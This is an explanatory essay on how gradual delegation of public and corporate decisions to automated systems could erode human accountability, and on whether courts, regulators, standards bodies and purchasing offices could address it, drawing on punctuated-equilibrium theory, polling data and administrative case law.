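# Using courts, regulators and standards bodies to address slow-moving AI risks

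## Slow delegation to AI and the institutions that could act on it

Public bodies and companies have long used software to help make decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a benefit or who gets a loan. An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends such decisions, with or without machine learning. As these systems improve, organisations give them more of the work, usually one task at a time. Gradual delegation is this transfer of decisions from people to automated systems in small, usually defensible steps.

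Some researchers think that delegating to AI in many small steps could do serious damage even without an accident or attack. Few voters follow the subject, so one proposal is to take it to courts, regulators, standards bodies and government purchasing offices, which can act without wide public attention. Others hold that a change of this size should be decided through open politics.

### An invented example: the benefits agency

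Suppose a benefits agency has 200 caseworkers, who each work 1,600 hours a year and together decide 400,000 applications a year. That gives them an average of 48 minutes per application, enough time to read the file, call an employer about a payslip that doesn't add up, and write down the reasons for the decision.

The agency then buys software that reads the file and recommends an outcome. The recommendations look sound and the backlog shrinks, so the agency does not replace caseworkers who retire. With 100 caseworkers, each case gets 24 minutes, and with 50 it gets 12. Once 20 remain, they have 32,000 hours between them, or 4.8 minutes per case. A person still signs every decision, but each of the 20 signs 20,000 a year, where a predecessor signed 2,000, and nobody has time to telephone the employer.

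Nobody at the agency ever proposed that software should decide who gets benefits, but there was a good argument for each cut. Applicants got their answers sooner, the budget fell, and a manager comparing one year with the year before would have found little to object to.

Gradual delegation harm is damage that builds up through such steps: lost accountability, lost skill, or a lost ability to reverse course. An applicant who asks why she was refused can find the official who signed, but that official spent less than five minutes on her file. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how to hand tasks to AI agents, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which people have no meaningful control over outcomes and are there merely to absorb the liability. It also warns that overseers who receive too many requests for approval may stop examining them. The agency loses skill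 as well, because the people who could work a file from scratch have retired and the remaining 20 get little practice. To return to 48 minutes a case, it would have to recruit 180 people, but few experienced colleagues are left to train them and the budget was moved to other uses long ago.

The signature in this example is a form of human review, which requires that a person check an automated decision and be able to change it. Caseworkers who approve the software's outputs without independent judgement are rubber-stamping. Shorter review may let more errors through, but even if the software were more accurate than the staff it replaced, the agency would still have lost most of its ability to explain its decisions or to manage without the system.

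### The argument that many such steps add up

One agency of this kind is an administrative problem, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many incremental steps across the economy, culture and the state could cause humans to lose influence permanently, even if AI capabilities never jump suddenly and no AI system seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues' first premise is that these large systems are currently "fairly aligned" with people, meaning they broadly produce what people want, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through voting, strikes and consumer choice, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, while firms need workers and customers with wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70%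 of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence matters more. It is also easier to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

The next premise is that AI weakens both holds as it replaces human work. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose business to firms that don't. In culture, AI systems come to produce and select more of what people read and watch. Governments automate because rival states do, and because software is cheaper, faster and more consistent than officials. Kulveit and colleagues call this second incentive administrative efficiency. But officials also interpret rules and sometimes refuse to apply them. On this view, the benefits agency lost 180 people who might have balked at an unjust instruction, as well as the time they spent checking. Kulveit and colleagues also draw a comparison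 with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to attend to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits might come to resemble them.

The remaining premises concern how the damage spreads. Companies can turn economic power into influence over law and public opinion, which brings them more economic power. A remedy in one area can also shift the burden to another. For example, if the state hands out the wealth that AI generates, people depend on the state instead of the labour market, and the state needs them less than it used to. The conclusion is that people end up permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

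This is a contested argument, not a measured trend. The conference version, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Position* (2025), is a position paper. The longer paper recommends that researchers develop measures of human influence, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. The premises also differ in strength. It is easy to believe that competition pushes firms to automate, but the claim that a state will neglect its people if it needs them less rests largely on historical comparison. The phrase "fairly aligned" gets little defence beyond a note that it doesn't mean completely aligned or aligned in every instance.

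In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that every feedback loop in the argument reinforces the risk, with society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He reads the history of technology as full of people who organised, formed coalitions and changed the course of an invention. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that people may notice what is happening and still fail to stop it, because the pressure on each system undermines the remedies available in the others. Jedlička is persuasive that the scenario leaves out most of the resistance. He doesn't show that the resistance would succeed, and he concludes that more futures are possible than the scenario allows.

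*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a strict test, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and also permanently lose every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence or temporary delegation does not qualify. The benefits agency is far from meeting this test, since a minister could order it to start hiring tomorrow. It is harder to say whether that order would still be realistic after twenty years and across thousands of agencies at once. Even readers who doubt the catastrophe can still think that a benefits office should be able to explain its refusals.

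### Why the problem draws little attention

Salience is how much attention the public and the media give an issue compared with others. Issues often gain it through a focusing event, a sudden, visible event such as a disaster that draws attention to a problem. Gradual delegation has no such event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats this as a defining feature of gradual loss of control, which no single agent brings about in a single event. In the invented agency, staffing fell over years, and there was no particular day when people stopped making the decisions.

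The people harmed are also hard to bring together. An applicant whom the agency wrongly refuses doesn't know the other applicants, so she can't tell whether her refusal is part of a pattern or just bad luck. Meanwhile, each step saves the finance department money and shortens the wait for most applicants. The people best placed to raise an alarm have often benefited from the latest change.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives this neglect a larger role, as the main mechanism of disempowerment. The paper describes government around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It defines "policy myopia" as the habit of attending to prominent issues with small consequences while neglecting less prominent ones with large consequences. In its account, each time a system bypasses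 human judgement, the institution gets worse at exercising that judgement, and so less able to contest the next bypass. The mechanism is plausible, but this paper too describes a scenario.

### Which AI risks the public names

AI in general got plenty of attention in 2026. Security incidents and calls to slow development kept it in the news, and NDTV's *US Midterms* listed unease about AI among the tensions of the US congressional campaign. The claim of low salience can therefore apply only to delegation.

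Even so, AI was a middling election issue. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh of 16 issues, while 84% said the same of the economy. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reported an AP-NORC poll in which about four in ten voters wanted Congress to give high priority to new AI laws, and twice as many wanted the same for living costs.

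Job loss is the main specific worry in surveys about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026), which asked about the next ten years, found 79%. Data centres, the large buildings that house the computers behind AI, are also unpopular. In Pew's election survey, 61% of voters dislike politicians who support building them nearby, and 8% like politicians who do. In one poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, more people named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern (29%) than job loss (21%). The people affected can see a lost job or a higher electricity bill, unlike the effects in the benefits agency example.

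The closest match to gradual delegation comes from a survey of 5,023 American adults that Pew Research Center (2025) ran in June 2025. Some 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high, and the survey asked them to give the main reason in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* sorted the answers:

| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share of those who did |
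|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| Harm to accurate information | 18% |
| Doubts about people's ability to control AI | 17% |
| Use for crime and other nefarious purposes | 11% |

The top answer is partly a worry about delegation, since people lose skills when they hand tasks over, but the replies that Pew quotes are about character and about children who no longer learn to think for themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, distinguishes disempowerment in an individual's own situation from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Most of the 27% seem to have the individual kind in mind. The reply that Pew quotes under "control" is a complaint that society will be too slow to regulate a fast technology. The categories are broad, so these figures can't rule out that some respondents were thinking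 of government offices. They do suggest that unease about what AI erodes is fairly common but has not yet led people to make demands about how institutions decide.

Expert ratings show a similar split. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons. Of the 24 risks considered, "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth when the 272 participants named their top concerns and twentieth when they rated severity. The severity scale probably explains some of the gap. It covered only the next five years, and its highest level meant harm on the order of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so slow damage gets a low rating. The same experts judged AI users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable, and placed the main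 responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### Institutions that can act without mass attention

A policy venue is an institution with authority to make binding or influential decisions on an issue. The most familiar is a legislature, whose members answer to voters and tend to take up issues voters already care about. Other venues take up issues for different reasons, such as a lawsuit or a contract renewal. A quiet route is an attempt to change policy through a venue that can act without mass public attention. The idea that changing the venue can change the outcome draws heavily on punctuated-equilibrium theory, a political-science account of why policy stays the same for long periods and then changes abruptly.

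Four venues matter most here.

- Courts decide disputes that affected people or organisations bring to them, and can declare a way of making decisions unlawful even if no politician has taken an interest.
- Sectoral regulators are agencies with powers over one field, such as banking, insurance or medical devices, and can set conditions on the software that firms in that field use.
- Standards bodies bring together committees, largely of technical experts, to write specifications that manufacturers and buyers then follow.
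- Purchasing offices choose what public bodies buy and on what terms, so they can attach requirements to a system before anyone installs it.

An applicant refused by the benefits agency could ask a court whether a 4.8-minute review and a signature count as a decision by an official. A financial regulator would probably have no power over the agency, though it could act against an insurer that used the same software. A technical standard might specify what a reviewer must be able to see and change. A purchasing office could make the contract conditional on the agency keeping enough trained staff to work without the system. All of these steps are possible even if most voters have never heard of the agency.

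Kulveit and colleagues think rules that mandate human oversight are likely to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They add that stopgaps may still be important steps towards something sturdier. For those who prefer open politics, the same incentive is a reason to make the issue prominent before legislating, since officials may find it harder to weaken a rule that many voters know about and want to keep.

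## Why moving an issue to another institution can change policy

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated-equilibrium theory from a long-term study of American national policy. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, 2018) illustrates it with German citizenship law. An act of 1913 remained in force after the Weimar Republic and the Third Reich had ended, and most later changes to the rules were small. In 1999 parliament replaced the act and opened citizenship to children born and raised in Germany, whatever their parents' descent.

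According to the theory, such breaks come when an issue reaches new institutions and people start to see it differently. They also tend to come when public attention rises, so the theory only partly supports the idea that policy can be changed without that attention.

### How a policy stays stable and then breaks

A legislature or president can take up only a few issues at a time, so governments leave most issues to small groups of specialists, which together handle thousands at once. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call such a group a policy subsystem. It typically includes officials, some legislators and the interest groups with the most at stake.

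A subsystem becomes a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. A monopoly needs an institution responsible for the field and a supportive policy image, the mix of facts and values through which people commonly understand an issue. Cairney's (2011) textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* describes how insiders protect that image. They present the main problem as solved, with only the implementation left, and describe what remains as dull or too technical for anyone else. Few outsiders then object, and those who do meet resistance, so policy changes little from year to year. Political scientists call this negative feedback because the system counteracts disturbances.

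The invented benefits agency could easily have such a monopoly. Its managers, the finance department and the software supplier would share an image of faster decisions at lower cost, and they could tell a worried caseworker that staffing levels are a matter for specialists.

A monopoly is at risk once a rival image spreads. Suppose people began to see the agency as a place where nobody can explain why the state refused someone money. The matter would then concern judges, auditors and legislators who had never taken an interest in caseload software. Their own concerns would change the image further and attract more participants, a process of positive feedback in which one change makes the next more likely. When public interest fades, the new laws and agencies usually stay, and a new period of stability begins.

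US crime policy went through such a phase in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three trends was the primary cause.

In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the outcome of a dispute depends on how many people take part in it. The losing side therefore has a reason to draw in more people to change who wins, which is called conflict expansion, while the winning side has a reason to keep the dispute private. *Introduction JEPP Special Issue on Policy Agendas* (2006) places this argument among the early classics of research on how issues reach the political agenda.

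Baumgartner and Jones added that government offers several places to continue a fight. A group that loses in one can appeal to the general public, or it can go "venue shopping" for the institution most likely to decide in its favour. Cairney points out that both strategies require a new way of describing the problem, but only the first requires a description simple and broad enough for everyone. A judge or a specialist committee will follow an argument about whether a 4.8-minute review is adequate, even though most newspaper readers would not. This is the closest the theory comes to recommending that a group pursue its case without a public campaign.

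### Nuclear power in the United States

Baumgartner and Jones developed their ideas by studying American civilian nuclear power, first in a 1991 article and then in their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). The book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), set out to follow eight issues through the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking, car safety and child abuse. They coded entries in the *New York Times* and the *Readers' Guide*, an index of magazine articles, along with information on Congress, interest groups, regulation and share prices. They also collected "reality checks", their term for data on the underlying social or economic problem, to see whether a problem had grown worse or had only become more prominent.

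In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". After that enthusiasm produced a policy, the public left the details to the industry and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Until 1975 the AEC was the main federal agency responsible for protecting the public from the hazards of civilian nuclear power (Walker 1997). But according to a history available from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it spent most of its attention and resources on developing weapons and promoting commercial nuclear power. Congress supervised the AEC through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose relationship with the agency the trade publication Power Magazine calls "symbiotic and sycophantic". A critic of reactor safety therefore had to complain to an agency that wanted more reactors, or to a committee on close terms with that agency.

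From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists began to press the safety question, which they could do through the commission's own licensing procedure. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) describes how a critic named Dan Ford discovered this route in the spring of 1971, while teaching himself about reactors. A commission notice in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, gave interested public groups thirty days to petition for a hearing on Boston Edison's application to run the new Pilgrim power station in Plymouth, Massachusetts. The press had ignored the notice, and Ford thought it unlikely that anyone would respond. He resolved to see that a hearing took place and started by asking Boston newspapers to publicize the deadline. The only result was a brief article in the *Boston Globe*.

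The procedure Ford found was little known, but any group that came across it could use it. He was using it to expand the conflict, because he wanted the public to learn about the plant through the hearing and be able to act.

Other venues followed in the 1970s. Press attention rose, and critical articles began to outnumber favourable ones. More congressional committees took up nuclear power, and they grew more hostile to it. Courts applied the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 to licensing decisions that the commission had already made, while state and local governments used planning law to delay construction. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant cemented the public's new view of nuclear power as dangerous, and private companies lost confidence in the industry. A monopoly that had lasted more than twenty years had ended. Baumgartner and Jones call this "subsystem collapse"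 in their 1991 article, though they acknowledge that collapse comes in degrees. The blog post *Subsystem collapse* reproduces the passage.

The case supports the claim that image and venue change together. It is harder to say what the smaller venues could have achieved without publicity, since the press was turning against nuclear power over the same years. Judges who ruled on reactor licences also relied on a law that came from an earlier and more public campaign. Environmental groups had lost regulatory decisions within one branch of government, so they appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved before. The resulting act gave the groups better access to the courts.

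### Tobacco lawsuits and migration rulings

The best-known example of a legal office setting off a national change is the lawsuits that American states brought against cigarette companies in the 1990s. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (2002), attribute most of the action to new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied. The settlement cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and ended tobacco advertising on billboards.

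However, smoking already had a bad reputation by then. The US surgeon general's 1964 report had firmly linked it to ill health, and from the mid-1970s health committees held more congressional hearings on tobacco than agriculture committees did. In the 1980s campaigners brought a series of prominent court cases. Mississippi's attorney general found a new legal route for an issue the public had known about for thirty years. Baumgartner and Jones mention the settlement only briefly, as an illustration, and don't try to separate the effect of the lawsuits from the effect of the changed image. The example would be closer to gradual delegation if hardly anyone had heard that cigarettes were harmful.

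Opponents can also move an issue to another institution, as happened with European migration policy. Virginie Guiraudon (2000) studied immigration policy in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union. As Baumgartner and colleagues summarise her findings, organisations that defended migrants' rights won cases in national courts, but their conservative opponents then appealed to the EU level and weakened those victories.

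Guiraudon's study also counts against a simple version of Schattschneider's argument. Taking immigration into electoral politics did not necessarily help the weaker side, because a group that loses in a narrow venue may lose by more in a wide one. This gives supporters of quiet routes a reason to keep some disputes away from elections. But the finding applies best to groups that many voters dislike, and it isn't clear that many voters dislike people who want a proper explanation for a refused benefit.

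### Change without public attention

Baumgartner and colleagues call access to the high political agenda "a precondition for major policy punctuations", although many reforms that reach that agenda still fail. Beyer and colleagues also say that political attention shifts before radical change occurs. If they are right, a group should not expect radical change while it keeps an issue with specialists.

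Policy also changes in smaller steps, as specialists bargain with one another and adjust it to new circumstances. A campaign that fails in one venue may succeed in another, and American states sometimes act on a problem that has not reached the national agenda. Baumgartner and colleagues also discuss research from the rival advocacy-coalition school, in which opposing groups modify some of their beliefs after dealing with each other for long enough. This can lead to substantial compromise and important policy changes without public upheaval. They also cite a 2004 study by Michael Berkman and Christopher Reenock, which found that incremental adjustments to how American states are administered can remove the need for sweeping reorganisation later.

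Gradual delegation happens in small steps, so small corrections may be a reasonable way to resist it. For instance, a rule that reviewers must record how long they spend on each file would not require a sudden, large policy change. But the corrections would have to keep up with the cuts they were meant to offset, which is difficult because the cuts save money and most of the corrections cost money.

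A venue that gets little public attention can just as easily protect the existing arrangement. Few people notice if a committee there does nothing, and established interests often have the most influence over it. Describing human review in technical terms can get it onto a specialist committee's agenda, but policy monopolies use the same kind of description to keep critics out. An advocate might win a precise rule on the design of a reviewer's screen and find that nobody on the committee thinks it is their job to ask whether the agency has enough reviewers.

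Public attention also has risks. The monopolies in nuclear power and pesticides both grew out of bursts of public enthusiasm, after which people left the details to experts. Cairney estimates that the costs of nuclear power took about twenty years to become clear, and by then the policy was too far advanced to reverse easily. If voters became excited about cheaper and faster public services, they could speed up delegation.

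### How public priorities reach policy

Another way to test a venue's value is to ask how closely it follows public concerns. Bryan Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson did this in a 2006 draft of the paper published as *Representation and American Governing Institutions* (2009). They expected public priorities to be reflected best in activities that are easy for outsiders to see and that face little institutional friction, the difficulty that rules and procedures add before a demand can become a decision. For example, a president can raise a topic in a speech almost at will, whereas a statute needs both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature.

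For the public's priorities they used Gallup surveys that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. They then correlated each topic's yearly share of the answers with the amount of activity on that topic in nine channels, over roughly the second half of the twentieth century. A correlation of 1 would mean that concern and activity rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The 2006 draft gives these averages across topics for six of the channels:

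| Channel | Average correlation with public priorities |
|---|---|
| Presidential State of the Union speeches | 0.37 |
| Congressional hearings | 0.32 |
| Bills introduced in Congress | 0.30 |
| *New York Times* stories | 0.30 |
| Executive orders | 0.14 |
| Statutes | 0.13 |

The order broadly fits the hypothesis. Legislation that the president formally requested from Congress had no relationship with public priorities at all.

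The draft includes a rough check on whether the higher figures reflect talk that does not lead to legislation. If public concern reaches statutes through hearings, multiplying the correlation between concern and hearings by the correlation between hearings and statutes should give roughly the observed correlation between concern and statutes. For energy, the predicted correlation is 0.76 × 0.43, or about 0.33, and the observed correlation is 0.38. For health, the prediction is 0.38 and the observed figure is 0.36. On these two topics, hearings appear to be a step towards legislation. Defence does not fit, with a predicted 0.18 and an observed 0.53, perhaps because Congress legislates on urgent military matters with fewer hearings.

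The averages for individual topics are more relevant to gradual delegation. Energy has the highest, at 0.51, while welfare is at about 0.06 and government operations has the lowest, at about −0.06. Decisions about how many people a benefits agency employs to check its software would probably fall under welfare or government operations. Jones and his co-authors suspect that policymakers are freer to weigh considerations other than public opinion when an issue matters less to the public.

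The friction hypothesis describes how well an institution transmits priorities that the public already has. The public has not made delegation a priority, so the hypothesis is not an argument for quiet routes. A low-friction venue would just transmit the public's concern about living costs more faithfully. The nine channels also include no court rulings, regulatory decisions, technical standards or public contracts. The closest channel is the solicitor general's briefs presenting the federal government's view to the Supreme Court, and these followed public priorities only weakly. The study is also correlational, so it cannot show whether officials responded to the public or both responded to the same events.

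### How strong the evidence is

Nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco are famous cases because their policy monopolies fell. Scotland's smoking ban, which *Using Devolution to Set the Agenda?* (Cairney, 2007) examines as a case of venue shift, also went through. Someone who studied only such cases would learn what successful campaigns have in common, but not how many other campaigns took the same steps and failed.

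To answer the worry that their pattern came from the cases they had selected, Jones and Baumgartner used much larger datasets. One covers yearly changes in sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, about 3,300 values. If government adjusted smoothly to events, those changes should form a bell curve, with many moderate changes and very few extreme ones. Cairney puts the expected number of extreme values at 15 to 20, but there were 75 increases of more than 160%, along with an unusually large number of tiny changes. By 2006 researchers had found similar patterns in Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium, and in American states and school districts.

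Those figures are strong evidence that policy changes in bursts. They are much weaker evidence that moving an issue to a new venue causes the bursts, because a budget series doesn't record who took which complaint where. A 2003 study by Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen, which Beyer and colleagues describe, compared 15 American datasets and found more severe bursts where collective action was harder. This evidence is somewhat closer, but the study measured what institutions produced and left out how advocates chose between them. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that the theory cannot predict the timing or outcome of change on a particular issue, and that observers can identify successful mobilisations only afterwards.

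Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Sarah Pralle's 2006 study of lawn pesticides in Canada and the United States found that policy differences can come from when groups mobilised and the order of events. Stricter rules in Canada therefore don't necessarily mean that Canadian institutions were more receptive.

Research shows that advocates choose venues with less calculation than the term "venue shopping" implies. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, examined how Canadian forest campaigners took their cause international. Her case study supports Baumgartner and Jones's basic account, but she found that groups often experiment. They also choose venues that suit their organisation and identity, and sometimes change venues because their understanding of the problem has changed. A group of lawyers might therefore take gradual delegation to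 court because it is familiar with litigation, even if going through a purchasing office would be quicker.

*Shopping in the political arena* reports a survey of state and local advocacy on charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, in three American states. Advocates favoured venues whose lawmakers shared their views. Most were also drawn to any venue already working on the issue, and limited resources restricted how many they could approach. They turned to the bodies that implement policy when sympathetic elected officials could pressure those bodies. The survey covers only one policy field in three states, and it examines where advocates went rather than whether they won. If the pattern holds more widely, an issue that no institution has yet taken up is at a disadvantage, because advocates would tend to pass it over for one that officials are already working on.

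The choice of venues also differs between countries. Beyer and colleagues note that the losing side has limited room for venue shopping in parliamentary systems, where opposition parties instead use their freedom to raise issues that embarrass the government. The European Union is closer to the American pattern. Sebastiaan Princen's research, which Baumgartner and colleagues and Beyer and colleagues both discuss, found that issues reach the EU's agenda from above, through political leaders, and from below, through experts who draft specific proposals in low-level working parties. Issues that come from below need no public attention at the start. Princen also found that getting an issue onto the EU's general agenda is easier than getting it onto the list of matters up for decision.

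## The case for courts: legal limits on handing decisions to machines

A judge who receives a proper claim has to rule on it, even if the press has never covered the issue, while a legislature can ignore the same issue for decades. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the US federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's description of this duty as a court's "virtually unflagging obligation" to exercise its jurisdiction.

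People who favour litigation add that most of the law they need already exists. Courts have long had rules about who may use public power and how, and many of these rules restrict agencies that want software to make their decisions. A single refused applicant with a lawyer can invoke them without allies in parliament, and the court can order the agency to hand over documents it would rather withhold.

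Judges developed these rules with human officials in mind, and scholars disagree about how well they fit machines. The Australian legal scholar Anna Huggins describes both views in *Addressing Disconnection* (2021). Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that American agencies could use machine learning comfortably within existing law. Huggins finds several gaps, and thinks that judges who decide one case at a time are badly placed to fix systemic problems.

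### Who may use the power

When a legislature gives a power to a particular official, courts start from the rule that only that official may use it. The English Court of Appeal relaxed this rule in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), after a food manufacturer complained that a civil servant had decided to requisition its factory. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so the law treats a decision made by an official on a minister's behalf as the minister's own, and the minister still answers to Parliament for it.

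Some legal powers must be exercised personally by the official who holds them. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court overturned the 1970s convictions of the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams for trying to escape from internment. A junior minister had considered his detention order, and the court held that the law required the secretary of state to consider it personally. Whether someone else may exercise a power depends on what the legislature intended, which judges infer from the wording of the statute and how much the person affected stands to lose.

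British courts have not clearly settled whether the Carltona principle extends to software. Lord Greene's reasoning depends on a responsible official, and a program can't take responsibility. But an agency can reply that its officials still decide and that the program is a tool, like a calculator. Huggins lists delegation to computers among the questions still open in Australia.

In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission had let state commissions decide which parts of their networks the big telephone companies must rent to competitors. The appeals court for Washington, DC, held that a federal agency may normally delegate such decisions to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it. The agency may take advice from outsiders as long as it makes the final decision itself. A litigator could argue that a supplier's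 software, whose settings nobody at the agency understands, is closer to an outsider than to a subordinate. That argument would extend the ruling, since the case did not involve software.

### Whether an official really decided

In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter offering to settle his debt for about A$839,000, including interest. A computer had produced the letter after an officer entered details into a template. Pintarich paid, but the office then told him the letter was a mistake and he owed more interest.

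In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no officer had concluded that Pintarich should be let off the interest, so there was no decision for him to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, observing that complex decisions without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional".

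Litigators like the majority's test because it suggests that a fully automated refusal has no legal force. But in this case the test meant that the agency wasn't bound by its own letter, and the taxpayer still had to pay. The test could also make it harder to challenge a machine's output. Courts in many systems review "decisions", and if an automated refusal doesn't count as one, the person refused may have nothing to appeal. Huggins treats the case as evidence of a gap between the legal meaning of a decision and the way agencies now work.

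A different doctrine applies when an official takes part but never departs from the software's answer. An official with discretion may not "fetter" it by committing in advance to a fixed answer. In the leading British case, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the Board refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the £25 rule because the Board had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An agency may therefore follow a general policy, and presumably a software recommendation, if exceptions are a real possibility.

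*Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970) is closer to rubber-stamping. The housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on good farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A caseworker who approves whatever a computer recommends does much the same. Australian courts ask for an "active intellectual process" from the decision-maker. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister lost because the statute required him to consider the public's submissions about a bridge personally, and he had not done so.

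Rubber-stamping is hard to prove. A caseworker who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be accepting its decisions without checking them, or the software may be right that often. An applicant would need the agency's records to tell the difference, but she sees only her own refusal.

### Reasons and fair procedures

US federal courts can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. The standard test, from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), requires an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its action. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected the government's unexplained retreat from a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the court also required the explanation to be genuine,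 and it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

British law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them, and judges often do too, on grounds of fairness. Australian federal statutes also include such duties. Huggins cites the legal scholar Will Bateman's argument that the reasons must come from the person who actually exercised the power, which raises doubts about machine-written reasons. These duties force an agency to keep someone who understands the case. That effect may weaken as software gets better at writing plausible explanations, because a judge who reads only the explanation can't easily tell whether it played any part in the decision.

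The US Constitution also forbids government to take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and some public benefits count as property. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets out how much process is due. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure leads to a wrong result, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
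- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

Eldridge lost because medical files were fairly reliable evidence and he could have a hearing afterwards. Welfare recipients had won in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required a hearing before the state cut off payments to people who might have nothing else to live on.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, apply this body of law to automated systems. They argue that people must learn that software played a part in their case and get enough detail to know what they would have to show to contest the result. The system should also be able to reproduce the decision later from the same inputs, so that the applicant can challenge the decision that was actually made. They also point out that many of the people affected can't afford a lawyer and that free legal services are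 severely limited, which makes a right to contest a refusal hard to use.

A related argument is that the software is itself a rule. Statutes often require agencies to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. Programmers who turn a statute into code make choices about its meaning, partly because, as Huggins explains, code has a narrower vocabulary than ordinary language and programmers prefer yes-or-no questions. If those choices settle thousands of cases, they have the effect of a rule. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), disabled people challenged an algorithm that had replaced nurses' judgement in setting their hours of home care. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm because the state had probably not given proper public notice of it.

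The notice-and-comment requirement comes closest to letting courts catch a delegation when it happens, rather than after a bad decision. But it is easy to satisfy, because an agency may adopt an algorithm once it has published it and read the comments. The federal version also exempts matters relating to public benefits, although other laws sometimes require comment on them anyway.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

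Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards.

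Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies might try to avoid it by adding a human signature. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in the law, because only the lender would count as making a decision, and the lender would not know how the score works. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it.

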